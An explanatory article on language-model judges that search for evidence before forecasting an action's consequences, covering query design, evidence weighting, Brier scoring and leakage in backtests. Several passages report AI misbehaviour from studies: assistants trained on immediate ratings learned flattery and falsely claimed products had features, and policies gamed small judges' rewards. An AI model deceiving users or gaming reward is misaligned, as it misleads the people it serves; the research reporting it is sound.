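# Language-model judges that search for evidence before predicting the outcome of an action

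## What is an outcome judge, and why let it search?

A language-model judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, used to score an answer, a piece of advice, or an action that a person or program is about to take. Most judges grade the text they are given. An outcome judge scores an action by predicting what would follow from it. A searching judge retrieves documents or web pages before scoring. A judge can do both, searching first and then predicting.

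Suppose a tenant whose boiler broke two weeks ago asks a chatbot whether to stop paying rent until the landlord repairs it. The chatbot says yes and drafts a firm, polite letter. An ordinary judge would grade the reply for clarity, tone and helpfulness. An outcome judge would estimate what happens to the tenant, such as whether the landlord fixes the boiler or sends an eviction notice. If it could search, it would first look up the city's tenancy rules.

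### How judges work and what developers do with the scores

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the ordinary judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), the inputs usually include criteria such as relevance or safety, and sometimes a reference answer. In the simplest format, the judge reads one answer and returns a number. For example, under a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gives a rating from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Other judges compare two answers and pick the better one. If the judge may lack reliable knowledge, the developer can give it a reference answer to grade against.

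Developers use the verdicts to rank models, to filter machine-written training data, and as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to produce whatever scored well. A judge's mistakes do the most damage when its verdicts are used as rewards, because training pushes the model toward anything the judge overrates. This is usually called reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models against small judges of 1.7 billion parameters, then had a much larger model grade the results. The small judges' scores climbed very high, but the larger model's scores eventually fell, and they fell furthest when the small judge gave its verdict without reasoning first.

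### Why good-looking advice can earn too high a score

With advice, the easiest thing to grade is how good it looks to the person who gets it. People turn out to be unreliable graders of that. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even where the user described deception or something illegal. The team then ran three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 participants. Those who got flattering replies came away surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants discussed a real conflict of their own, that willingness was about 10 percent lower than after a less flattering conversation. They still rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the models more, so a developer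 who trains on such ratings is training for flattery. (The experiments measured what people intended to do, not what they later did.)

Advice can also pass inspection without doing lasting good. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about health, careers or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. An automated grader screened every message, and after reviewing those it flagged, the researchers judged 0.09 percent of messages potentially harmful. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of the advised participants said they had followed the advice, but the advised group's well-being was no better than the hobby group's. The grader was checking for harm, so its scores could not show whether the advice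 helped. In a different setting, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, reported that participants found AI advisers more rational and convincing than human ones, but donated no differently after consulting an AI, a person or nobody.

### Judging advice by its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that someone who rates advice on the spot is predicting how things will turn out. The advice itself influences that prediction, so an assistant can raise its rating by raising hopes. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), uses a language model to simulate what the user would do next and what would result, then shows the evaluator that outcome before the verdict. The simulator and evaluator together amount to an outcome judge. In the main test, a customer in an imaginary shop needs,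 say, a television with 8K resolution and must choose among three sets whose features only the chatbot can see. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable set scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, played the customer and also simulated the outcomes.

When feedback came right after the conversation, the assistant learned to please the customer. Its satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customer's true utility fell to −0.71. Assistants trained this way falsely told customers that sets had certain features. When feedback came after the simulated outcome, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. Ratings right after the conversation barely differed,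 at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. But true utility was −0.16 with the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 with the one trained on hindsight, and the regret rates were 64 and 23 percent, respectively.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator need not be accurate for this to work, because its errors do not depend on what the assistant said and the assistant gains nothing by distorting them. As some support, they found that utility was still positive, at 0.12, when they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small assistant's own model. But their argument concerns the incentive to deceive. A judge that predicts the wrong outcome will still reward the wrong advice, even if the adviser is honest. Prediction was also unusually easy in the shop, where a table listed every feature of every television. The tenant's city has no such table. RLHS did not ground its simulated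 outcomes in retrieved documents, and none existed for an invented shop.

In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted less clear-cut consequences, also without retrieval. Their system starts from a piece of advice and lists events that could follow, then events that could follow from those. It labels each with a likelihood, a time horizon (days, months or years) and a severity. It then identifies the groups of people whom the most likely and most severe events would affect, describes their probable concerns, and passes all this back to the model so that it can rewrite the advice. The team also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm if somebody acted on the answer. A human annotator verified the prompts, and the team reported an improvement of more than 20 percent on them. That figure measures how well the system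 recognises and handles risk, not whether the projected events would have happened. The system based all its projections on patterns the model had learned in training from news articles and other text.

### What search can add

An unaided judge, one without search, has to answer from what it learned in training, and its training data stops at a cutoff date. If the tenant's city changed its rules on withholding rent last month, the judge will apply the old rules, and its output may not show that they are out of date.

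A model's training data is uneven even for the period before its cutoff. The model may have seen thousands of pages on tenancy law but only two, or none, on this city's ordinance, and general fluency doesn't make up for the missing details. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) notes that language models often struggle to anticipate what their own actions will do in a particular environment. In its experiments, a small model was trained to predict what it would observe after each action in a text-based household simulation. Its success rate on the chores rose from 13 to about 33 percent, with no reward for finishing them, because it had learned about that particular environment. A judge of the tenant's options can't learn by practising on landlords, but it can search for the ordinance and read it before making a prediction.

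A language model that lacks a detail, such as a statute number, a filing deadline or a grace period, will often invent a plausible one. A judge that invents a 30-day grace period will then predict that the tenant has a month without trouble. An unaided model also can't be relied on to catch invented details in someone else's answer. Liang and colleagues ran a benchmark in which a model has to say whether a response contains made-up content. Before they trained it, Llama-3-8B was right 57 percent of the time on question answering, where guessing would be right about half the time. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to the error rates of current models, but it does show the problem that retrieval is supposed to fix by giving the judge evidence to check claims against.

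In the notation above, search changes C but not J. The judge finds the right context or a reference answer itself instead of relying on a person for it, but the search steps introduce their own errors.

### Looking up a fact and predicting an outcome

A judge can establish whether a city lets tenants withhold rent by finding a page that states the rule and reading it correctly. But it can't look up whether a particular landlord will file for eviction if a tenant does so, because the tenant hasn't acted yet. The same problem arises in *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026), a system for rehearsing public reactions to product and policy changes. The evidence an organisation would most like to have is the reaction itself, which doesn't exist until after the decision.

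*Future-as-Label* (2026), a method for training forecasters on how events turned out, distinguishes a judge that only re-reads what the predictor already had, and so can pass on its own biases and limitations, from a resolved outcome, which adds information that was unavailable when the forecast was made. Retrieved documents fall between the two because they add information, but only about the past and present. For the tenant, a search might find the text of the ordinance, the landlord's earlier court filings, and the base rate, meaning how often similar disputes end in an eviction case. The judge still has to predict the outcome from this evidence. If a retrieved page states the outcome, which can happen when researchers test a judge on past events, the judge is looking up the answer and the test suffers from leakage.

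### Scoring a prediction

Even a well-researched prediction can turn out wrong, so a good judge states a probability. The most common way to score these probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

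Suppose the judge first estimates a 0.3 chance that the tenant will receive an eviction notice within three months. It then searches, finds that the city does not protect tenants who withhold rent, and raises its estimate to 0.6.

| Forecast | Score if the notice comes | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, before the search | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 0.6, after the search | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

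The search moved the forecast from 0.3 to 0.6, which improves the score by 0.33 if the notice comes and worsens it by 0.27 if it does not. One case is therefore not enough to judge whether the search was worth making. Over many such cases, the move improves the average score if notices arrive more than 45 percent of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

Calibration is a narrower property. A judge is well calibrated if things it gives a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time, and the same holds for its other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make a judge useful. If 30 out of 100 tenants will get a notice, a judge that gives every tenant a probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but it cannot tell which tenants are more likely to get one. Suppose a second judge gives 40 of the tenants a probability of 0.6, and 24 of them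 get a notice, while it gives the other 60 a probability of 0.1, and 6 of them do. This judge is just as well calibrated, and its Brier score is better, at 0.15. Search helps mainly by making it possible to separate tenants in this way, since it can find details that distinguish one tenant's case from another's.

### Few direct tests on advice

Few studies directly test whether judges can predict the consequences of advice, but Augur comes close. Khedar and colleagues collected fifty real product and policy changes with known results and asked models to pick the right one of five verdicts, such as shipping the change, revising it or delaying it. Guessing would score 20 percent. Three leading commercial models scored between 38 and 46 percent with the original prompt, and between 66 and 80 percent once the prompt defined the five verdicts and discouraged hedging. Such a large change from wording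 alone is a reason for caution about all scores of this kind. One author assigned the correct verdicts in a single pass, with help from one of the models under test. The researchers also compared forecasts with and without simulated public reactions, but that comparison doesn't show whether search helps.

Other work on advice has not tested a judge's forecasts against observed consequences. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) follows the lifetime effects of a chatbot's saving and investment advice, but only in an economic model. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), people ranked replies by how much they would help in the longer term, and those rankings are themselves predictions. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues followed real people for weeks but did not ask a judge to forecast how they would fare. Such tests are scarce because consequences take time to arrive,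 a fair test needs a comparison group that did not get the advice, and there are ethical limits to giving people bad advice to see what happens.

Most of the evidence on searching judges therefore comes from related tasks whose answers are on record or arrive soon. Researchers have had models predict how clinical trials and public events will turn out, which research ideas will work, and what an action on a computer will do. They have also had models check facts, which is lookup rather than prediction but shows most clearly how a judge handles its sources. None of these tasks accounts for the possibility that someone who gets advice won't follow it. In the British trial, about a quarter of those who got advice did not report following it.

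## How does a searching judge get from an action to a prediction?

Most methods for searching judges come from research on forecasting public events. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built the system that later work has used as a template. The system writes search queries, retrieves news articles, discards the irrelevant ones and summarises the rest. It then makes several forecasts from the summaries and averages them. The team tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions that opened after the models' training cutoff, taken from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

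| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without retrieval or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 0.186 |
| Full system, with retrieval and fine-tuning | 0.179 |
| Combined forecast of the platforms' users | 0.149 |

Fine-tuning here means further training on written reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the human crowd's. Retrieval accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement, though the full system was still less accurate than the crowd. The models date from 2023, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Later systems have mostly kept the same steps and changed how each one works.

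The same steps apply to the tenant with the broken boiler, where the judge must predict whether withholding rent will lead to eviction proceedings. All the facts and figures in this example are invented.

### Stating the question

The question "What will happen to the tenant?" is too vague to research or score. Each question in Halawi and colleagues' dataset has a background description, a rule for deciding the answer, and dates. One question was whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before 1 May 2023. Under its rule, a launch counted only if the rocket left the pad intact and under its own power.

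A usable question for the tenant is whether the landlord will file an eviction case in court by 31 May if the tenant pays no rent from 1 March until the heating works. The outcome has to be exact because a landlord can send an eviction notice without ever going to court. The judge also needs to know the tenant's situation, which here is that the tenant has complained in writing, has never missed a payment before, and plans to keep the withheld rent in an ordinary bank account.

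Unlike most forecasting questions, this one depends on an action. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) tested forecasters on a replay of three months of news. They chose events that the forecasters could not influence, because otherwise they would have had to simulate what would have happened after each different action. A judge of advice can't avoid that problem. It should at least make a second prediction, such as whether the landlord would file a case if the tenant kept paying and called the city's housing inspectors. Without that comparison, the judge can't tell how much of the risk comes from the advice.

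### Writing the queries

Halawi and colleagues first had a model write search queries directly from the question, but those queries missed considerations that often matter. They added a second prompt that splits the question into sub-questions and writes a query for each. For an election, the first prompt leads to searches for polls, while the second also covers campaign money and the economy. The team kept both prompts because their queries overlapped little and found similarly relevant articles.

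Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, a test of forecasting agents on prediction-market questions, give each query a purpose. Their four purposes fit the tenant's case well:

| Purpose | What the query looks for | Example for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | The rule or source that will settle the question | housing court case search, plus the city's name |
| Current evidence | The latest relevant facts | rent withholding law heating repairs 2026 |
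| Base rate | How often similar events occur | share of rent-withholding disputes that reach court |
| Counterevidence | Reasons the likely outcome may not happen | landlord repaired heating after tenant withheld rent |

The base-rate query is easy to forget because the tenant's story doesn't mention other tenants. Without it, the judge may rely on news stories, which are more likely to cover a dispute that ends in court than one that ends with a new boiler. The counterevidence query helps when the judge already expects an eviction and would otherwise search only for eviction stories.

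### Fixed or agentic search

In a fixed search, the system writes all the queries in advance and runs them once. Halawi and colleagues' system works this way. *RAP* (2026), a test of predicting which research topics will attract attention, includes a fixed-search condition in which the system prepares twenty queries before the model starts to answer. Fixed search takes little compute, and researchers can easily give several models the same evidence.

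In an agentic search, the model chooses each query after seeing the earlier results. The agent in *Hindcast* (2026) starts with a batch of queries about the claim and its likely causes. It then reads the results, writes a short note on how confident it is and what evidence is missing, and searches for that evidence. It stops when it is confident enough, when new queries turn up little, or when it runs out of rounds (three by default).

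Suppose the tenant's judge finds a city ordinance that protects people who withhold rent only if they deposit the money with the court each month. An agentic judge can then search for how the deposits work and what happens to tenants who skip them. A fixed search would include those queries only if the model had guessed the condition in advance.

Goel and colleagues measured how much this flexibility can matter by having GPT-5.5 forecast each event one day before it was due to be settled. With full agentic search, it named the right outcome 31.2 percent of the time, about double its accuracy when it was given the results of a single query made from the question's title. But one query is a very weak fixed search. The gain was much smaller in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), where agentic search improved the Brier score by 0.003 over three pre-written queries with the better of two search services.

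A long search also produces more text than a model can easily keep track of. In Murphy's (2026) *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the model updates a short summary at every step, with its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. Adding the summary improved forecasts with two Gemini models but not with GPT-5.4. Notes can also preserve a mistake. In one of Tao and colleagues' cases, four models forecast whether Norway's central bank would raise interest rates, which it did. The models repeatedly emphasized weak inflation in their notes, and the probability they gave to an increase drifted down while the market's rose.

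### Choosing where to search

Halawi and colleagues compared five news services and picked the two that returned the most relevant articles. The choice of search service can matter as much as the choice of model. Tao and colleagues sent the same initial queries to four commercial search services, and about four in five of the pages appeared in only one service's results. Switching services changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of four models differed by 0.027 when given the same evidence.

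A developer can also restrict the judge to a fixed archive. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compared an archive with date-limited web search. All eight models scored higher with web search, but by an average of less than one point on a 100-point scale. Some of that gain may come from later pages that the date limit failed to exclude.

A news archive would be a poor choice for the tenant, because the ordinance is on the city's website and the landlord's past cases are in a court database that an ordinary web search may not reach. Tao and colleagues found a similar problem with a question about an album's first-week sales. Every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 units, while traders in the prediction market were almost certain the album would sell more than 50,000. It sold 61,000. The useful information was in sales-tracking data, which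 the search services did not return.

### Filtering, reading and summarising

A broad search returns many irrelevant pages. Halawi and colleagues had a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, rate each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, which cut the cost of this step by 70 percent. The system dropped low-scoring articles, had GPT-3.5 summarise the rest, and passed the 15 most relevant summaries to the forecasting model. In their tuning runs, ranking by relevance worked better than ranking by date.

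The system's Brier score improved from 0.179 overall to 0.175 on questions where it had found at least five relevant articles, but this doesn't show that more articles make better forecasts. The human crowd's score improved even more on those questions, from 0.149 to 0.142, so they were probably just easier.

Each shortcut can remove a detail that the prediction depends on. The tenant's ordinance might be titled "Residential Maintenance Code" and mention withheld rent only on page 14, so a filter that checks only the first 250 words would probably discard it. A summary could do more damage by keeping the rule but dropping a condition. "Tenants may withhold rent if the heating fails" is a fair summary of the ordinance for most purposes, but it omits the deposit condition, which is the reason this tenant has no protection. However, when Murphy's system summarized search results, cutting them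 from about 7,600 characters per step to about 800, the forecasts in one comparison were about as accurate as those made from the full text.

### Updating by odds

Halawi and colleagues' system reaches its prediction by reasoning in prose. Its best prompt has the model restate the question, argue for both outcomes, weigh the arguments and give a first probability. The model then checks that probability for overconfidence and against historical base rates. Readers can follow the written explanation, but they can't tell from it how much each piece of evidence changed the forecast.

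Bayes' rule makes those steps explicit. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the outcome happens, divided by the probability of seeing it if the outcome does not. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

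Suppose 20 percent of similar disputes end in a court filing. The prior odds of a filing are then 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The judge then finds three relevant facts. The middle columns show how common each fact is in disputes that end in a filing and in those that don't.

| Evidence | Reached court | Did not | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.20 |
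| Tenant won't deposit the rent with the court | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Landlord has sued other tenants over unpaid rent | 45% | 15% | 3 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Landlord has booked a heating engineer | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

To turn the final odds back into a probability, the judge divides them by one plus themselves: 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.43.

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the facts are independent once the outcome is fixed, which may not be true. If landlords who often sue also tend to neglect repairs, the second and third facts overlap, and the judge should adjust the third ratio to account for the second fact. A real judge also won't have a table of percentages and will have to estimate the ratios.

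Those estimates can be poor enough to cancel the advantage of the formula. Murphy had a model rate how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, then combined the ratings by Bayes' rule. On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of about 0.117. When the model instead wrote down an updated probability after each search, the score was better, at about 0.088. The formula worked best when Murphy reduced the weight of each batch (on the logarithmic scale) to about a third of its calculated value, a correction meant for overlapping evidence.

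### Why copied reports count once

The tenant's judge found a local newspaper article about the landlord's earlier lawsuits. Suppose it then finds the same article on a second website. Given the first copy, the second is equally likely to exist whether or not the landlord will file a case, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 0.43. A judge that multiplies the odds by 3 again will wrongly raise them to 2.25, and the probability to 0.69.

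Copies are common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English-language articles and linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many copies' partners were missing from the sample. The team then gave four models false claims about invented people. When the models were given three identical reports from different outlets instead of one report, the share of claims accepted rose from 6 to 71 percent for Llama 3.2 and from 21 to 90 percent for phi4, both small models. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant rise, and it accepted none of the claims once a note explained that the reports were reprints of one story.

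Other experiments found weaker effects. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models discount exact repetitions to some extent. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), up to five copies of a document made little difference to how often models answered correctly. Copies seem to matter most when a model has no other information about the claim. Metales and colleagues found that phi4 accepted only 24 percent of false claims that contradicted well-known facts, even after three copies. A judge probably has no prior information about a particular landlord, so its situation is closer to the case of the invented people.

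The simplest remedy is to merge copies before the judge reads them. Metales and colleagues mixed copied false claims into a stream of real articles. When they showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, the share of false claims it accepted fell from more than half to 9 percent. But text matching can miss rewritten copies. Their matching program linked none of the articles that language models had reworded.

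Two reports can also share a source without being copies. Suppose two journalists separately interview the same neighbour about the landlord. The second interview might correct a misunderstanding in the first, but it adds less than an interview with somebody else would. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such reports should count in a simplified setting where each report is right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, as about 1.7 if their errors are moderately related (a correlation of 0.3), and as one if they are copies.

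Telling a model to count each source once can make its answers less accurate. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly. When reports from the same source had unrelated errors, following it moved the models' answers further from the correct probability, because they ignored useful evidence. A judge should merge exact copies and give partial weight to reports that are partly independent.

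### Building a model before searching

AuditForecast, a system described in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026), starts with a brief search for context. It then chooses a simple quantitative model of the question, if one fits, and searches for the numbers the model needs. This gives a base probability. Next, it looks for current developments that the model leaves out, merges any that have the same underlying cause to avoid double counting, and gives each one a likelihood ratio. A program then multiplies the base odds by these ratios.

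One question asked whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The system treated the day's price change as random, with no tendency to rise or fall. It looked up the latest price, $296.71, and estimated a typical daily movement of 1.53 percent. From these it calculated a base probability of 0.236, or odds of 0.308. It then made three adjustments:

- ×0.85 because stock-index futures had fallen overnight
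- ×0.78 because the shares had repeatedly passed $300 during the day and then closed lower
- ×1.12 because of strong earnings and a share buyback

The final odds were 0.229, a probability of 0.19. Apple closed below $300. Three research agents that gathered evidence more freely ran roughly two to three times as many searches and gave probabilities of 0.75, 0.45 and 0.43. The team chose this example, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of how well it performs.

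The team also tested the order of the steps on 37 events. Building the model first and using it to guide the search took 11.7 searches per question on average, and the base probabilities had a Brier score of 0.0802. Searching first and then building a model from the results took 23.9 searches and scored 0.0882. The model-first order clearly needed fewer searches, but the difference in accuracy is small for 37 events and concerns the base probability before any adjustments. On the same events, the final forecasts scored 0.0764 with the complete method, 0.0824 without the check for overlapping causes, and 0.0815 when the language model weighed the adjustments in prose. This is in the opposite direction from Murphy's result. One possible reason is that AuditForecast applies a few adjustments, sized by hand, to a calculated base, whereas Murphy's version had to estimate a ratio for every batch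 of search results.

Share prices suit this approach because standard models and good data exist for them. For the tenant, the model might be a single fraction, the number of rent-withholding disputes that reached court divided by the number of all such disputes. The judge would then at least know which two numbers to look for. The court may publish the first, but possibly nobody counts the disputes that never get there. In cases like this, AuditForecast lets the language model estimate the base probability from whatever it can find, which removes much of the method's advantage.

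### Combining several runs

Running the same judge twice can produce different forecasts, especially with agentic search, where an early result changes every later query. Murphy gives the example of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Five runs started at 0.5. In one, the judge lowered its forecast to 0.05 after finding that attempts to rename places usually fail, then raised it to 0.65 after finding President Trump's order and the change on Google Maps. Its final forecast was 0.28, because it reasoned that the site used static map images that take years to update. The site did not make the change. The other four runs did not consider the static maps, and the five final forecasts averaged 0.57.

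In that case the average was worse than the best run, but nobody could have known in advance which run to trust. Murphy found that accuracy across 400 questions improved with more runs. Halawi and colleagues combined six forecasts, three from ordinary GPT-4 with different prompts and three from their fine-tuned version. They used a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outliers, because it did best of the five methods they tried.

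Suppose five runs of the tenant's judge give 0.38, 0.41, 0.43, 0.45 and 0.69, and the last run counted the copied article twice. The plain average is 0.47. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging gives 0.43. But if all five runs had counted the article twice, no method of averaging would have removed the error.

### Turning the prediction into a score

The judge has to evaluate the advice as well as estimate the probability of eviction. One option is to have the model rate the advice directly. In *Under the Influence* (2026), models rated advised actions from −1 to 1 before seeing what followed. The ratings averaged 0.54 for well-meant advice and −0.47 for malicious advice. Distinguishing helpful advice from sabotage is a fairly easy test, though, and a single rating doesn't show whether the model judged a bad outcome to be likely or just very bad.

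The alternative is to predict the important outcomes separately and assign a value to each. Suppose the developer assigns 0.5 to having working heating within a month and −1 to a court case, and the judge predicts both outcomes for two actions.

| Action | Heating works within a month | Court case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold rent | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.43 = −0.08 |
| Keep paying and call the inspectors | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.28 |

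The judge should therefore mark the advice down. If it had used only the base rate of 0.20 for a court case, withholding rent would have scored 0.15, and a judge that looked at this action alone might have approved it. But search can't determine how much each outcome matters to the tenant. A tenant with a newborn baby may reasonably care more about the heating and less about the risk of going to court.

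This score measures the quality of the advice. A Brier score would measure the accuracy of the judge's forecasts, but it can't be calculated until 31 May. Even then, the tenant will have taken at most one of the two actions, so at least one of the judge's forecasts will never have an outcome to check it against.

### How the losses multiply

Search improves a prediction only if the judge finds useful evidence, reads it and applies it correctly. On the album question, the judge failed at the first stage because its searches never returned the sales data. AuditForecast sometimes failed at the second. On one day, news of a ceasefire involving Iran was driving share prices. The news often appeared in the system's search summaries, but the system included it as a factor in only about half of its forecasts for that day's share-price questions. The third kind of failure occurred on a question about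 whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Four models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so only a completely full week would have been enough. Three of them still gave this a probability between 0.43 and 0.60, while the market gave it 0.06.

Tao and colleagues took cases where forecasters had done much worse than the market and asked a model that knew the outcomes to identify the causes. The model attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misreading. The balance may differ for other tasks, but losses at any stage reduce what the later stages can contribute.

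Suppose the tenant's judge has a 0.8 chance of finding the deposit condition in the ordinance. If it finds the condition, it has a 0.7 chance of noticing it and keeping it through the filtering and summarising. If it keeps the condition, it has a 0.9 chance of applying it correctly. These numbers are invented, but they show how fairly good stages can add up to a mediocre process:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

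The judge benefits from the condition only about half the time. The rest of the time, it may do no better than it would without searching, and it can do worse. If it reads that tenants may withhold rent but loses the condition about deposits, it will lower its forecast of a court case instead of raising it. Improving the weakest stage helps most. Raising 0.7 to 0.8 would bring the total to 0.576, while raising 0.9 to 1 would bring it to 0.56.

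## How is the gain from search measured without leaking the answer?

The basic experiment runs one model twice on the same questions, once with search and once without, and scores both sets of forecasts against what happened. For each question, the gain from search is

gain = (forecast without search − outcome)² − (forecast with search − outcome)²

The average gain from search is the improvement in the Brier score over all questions. The runs with and without search need the same questions because some are much harder than others. A searching judge that happened to get easier questions would score better even if its searches found nothing.

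The test also needs many questions, because each one has only one outcome. Suppose every tenant in a group has a true 0.7 chance of being sued, and search moves the judge's forecast from 0.6 to 0.7. The score improves by 0.07 for each tenant who is sued and worsens by 0.13 for each tenant who isn't. The average gain is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, and the test needs about 340 tenants for a gain that small to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

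Researchers can ask about open events and wait for the outcomes, but most prefer to backtest by asking about events that are already settled, so they can score the forecasts immediately. The judge must then forecast as if on an earlier date, and any information it gets from after that date is leakage. Leakage can make the measured gain from search too high or too low, depending on where it enters.

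| Leak | Forecasts it helps | Measured gain from search |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the outcome in training | Both | Usually too small |
| The choice of questions gives the answer away | Both | Usually too small |
| A retrieved page reveals the outcome | Only those with search | Too large |
| A search finds other people's forecasts | Only those with search | Larger, but partly copied |

### Outcomes the model saw in training

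The safest questions are those settled after the model's training cutoff, but every new model makes more of the old questions unusable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models could instead be told to ignore what they learned after a certain date. They gave nine models about 470 settled questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap in performance between questions settled before and after the models' cutoffs.

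The later questions might simply have been harder, so the team compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions resolved after both models' training data ended, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the leak. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events, yet their scores showed a larger gap than other models' scores did.

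Stated cutoffs aren't fully reliable either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When a prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. It may have guessed, since the press had discussed a visit in October, but the paper recommends leaving a gap of a few months after any stated cutoff.

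### Answers that arrive through search

Most backtests use search engines' date filters to limit what the search can return. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on about 390 settled forecasting questions, with roughly 100 pages per question. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar link to news of a launch in December 2023.

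Checking the date printed on a page doesn't always help. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak the answer by what it leaves out. For a question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the filter returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

Tao and colleagues ran a similar check for ForecastGym. After 60 of their questions had settled, they repeated two of the original queries for each question, using the date filters built into three search services. In both studies, a language model that was given the outcome judged which results revealed it.

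| Date-filtered service | Study | Questions where results revealed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | El Lahib and colleagues | 41% |
| DuckDuckGo | El Lahib and colleagues | 55% |
| Serper (Google results) | Tao and colleagues | 43% |
| Tavily | Tao and colleagues | 60% |
| Exa | Tao and colleagues | 92% |

The checking model sometimes raised false alarms. It flagged 10 percent of questions in Tao and colleagues' original recordings, which were made before the events, mostly because of mistakes or because the answer was already clear. The rates after settlement are still far higher.

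Leaks on this scale can make search seem to improve forecasts when it doesn't. El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without search, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. The clean pages added almost nothing, but the model received about 74 of them at once, and a better selection might have helped more. Tao and colleagues found a similar effect with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 0.080 with Exa's filtered results and 0.224 with results that Tavily had returned while the questions were open.

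A search engine can leak the answer even when every page it returns predates the forecast. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, a year before the Covid-19 outbreak. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results, probably because the engine's ranking reflected what people became interested in later. Removing pages can't fix this, since the clue is in their order. One remedy is to rank pages with a simple keyword method that uses only documents from before the forecast date.

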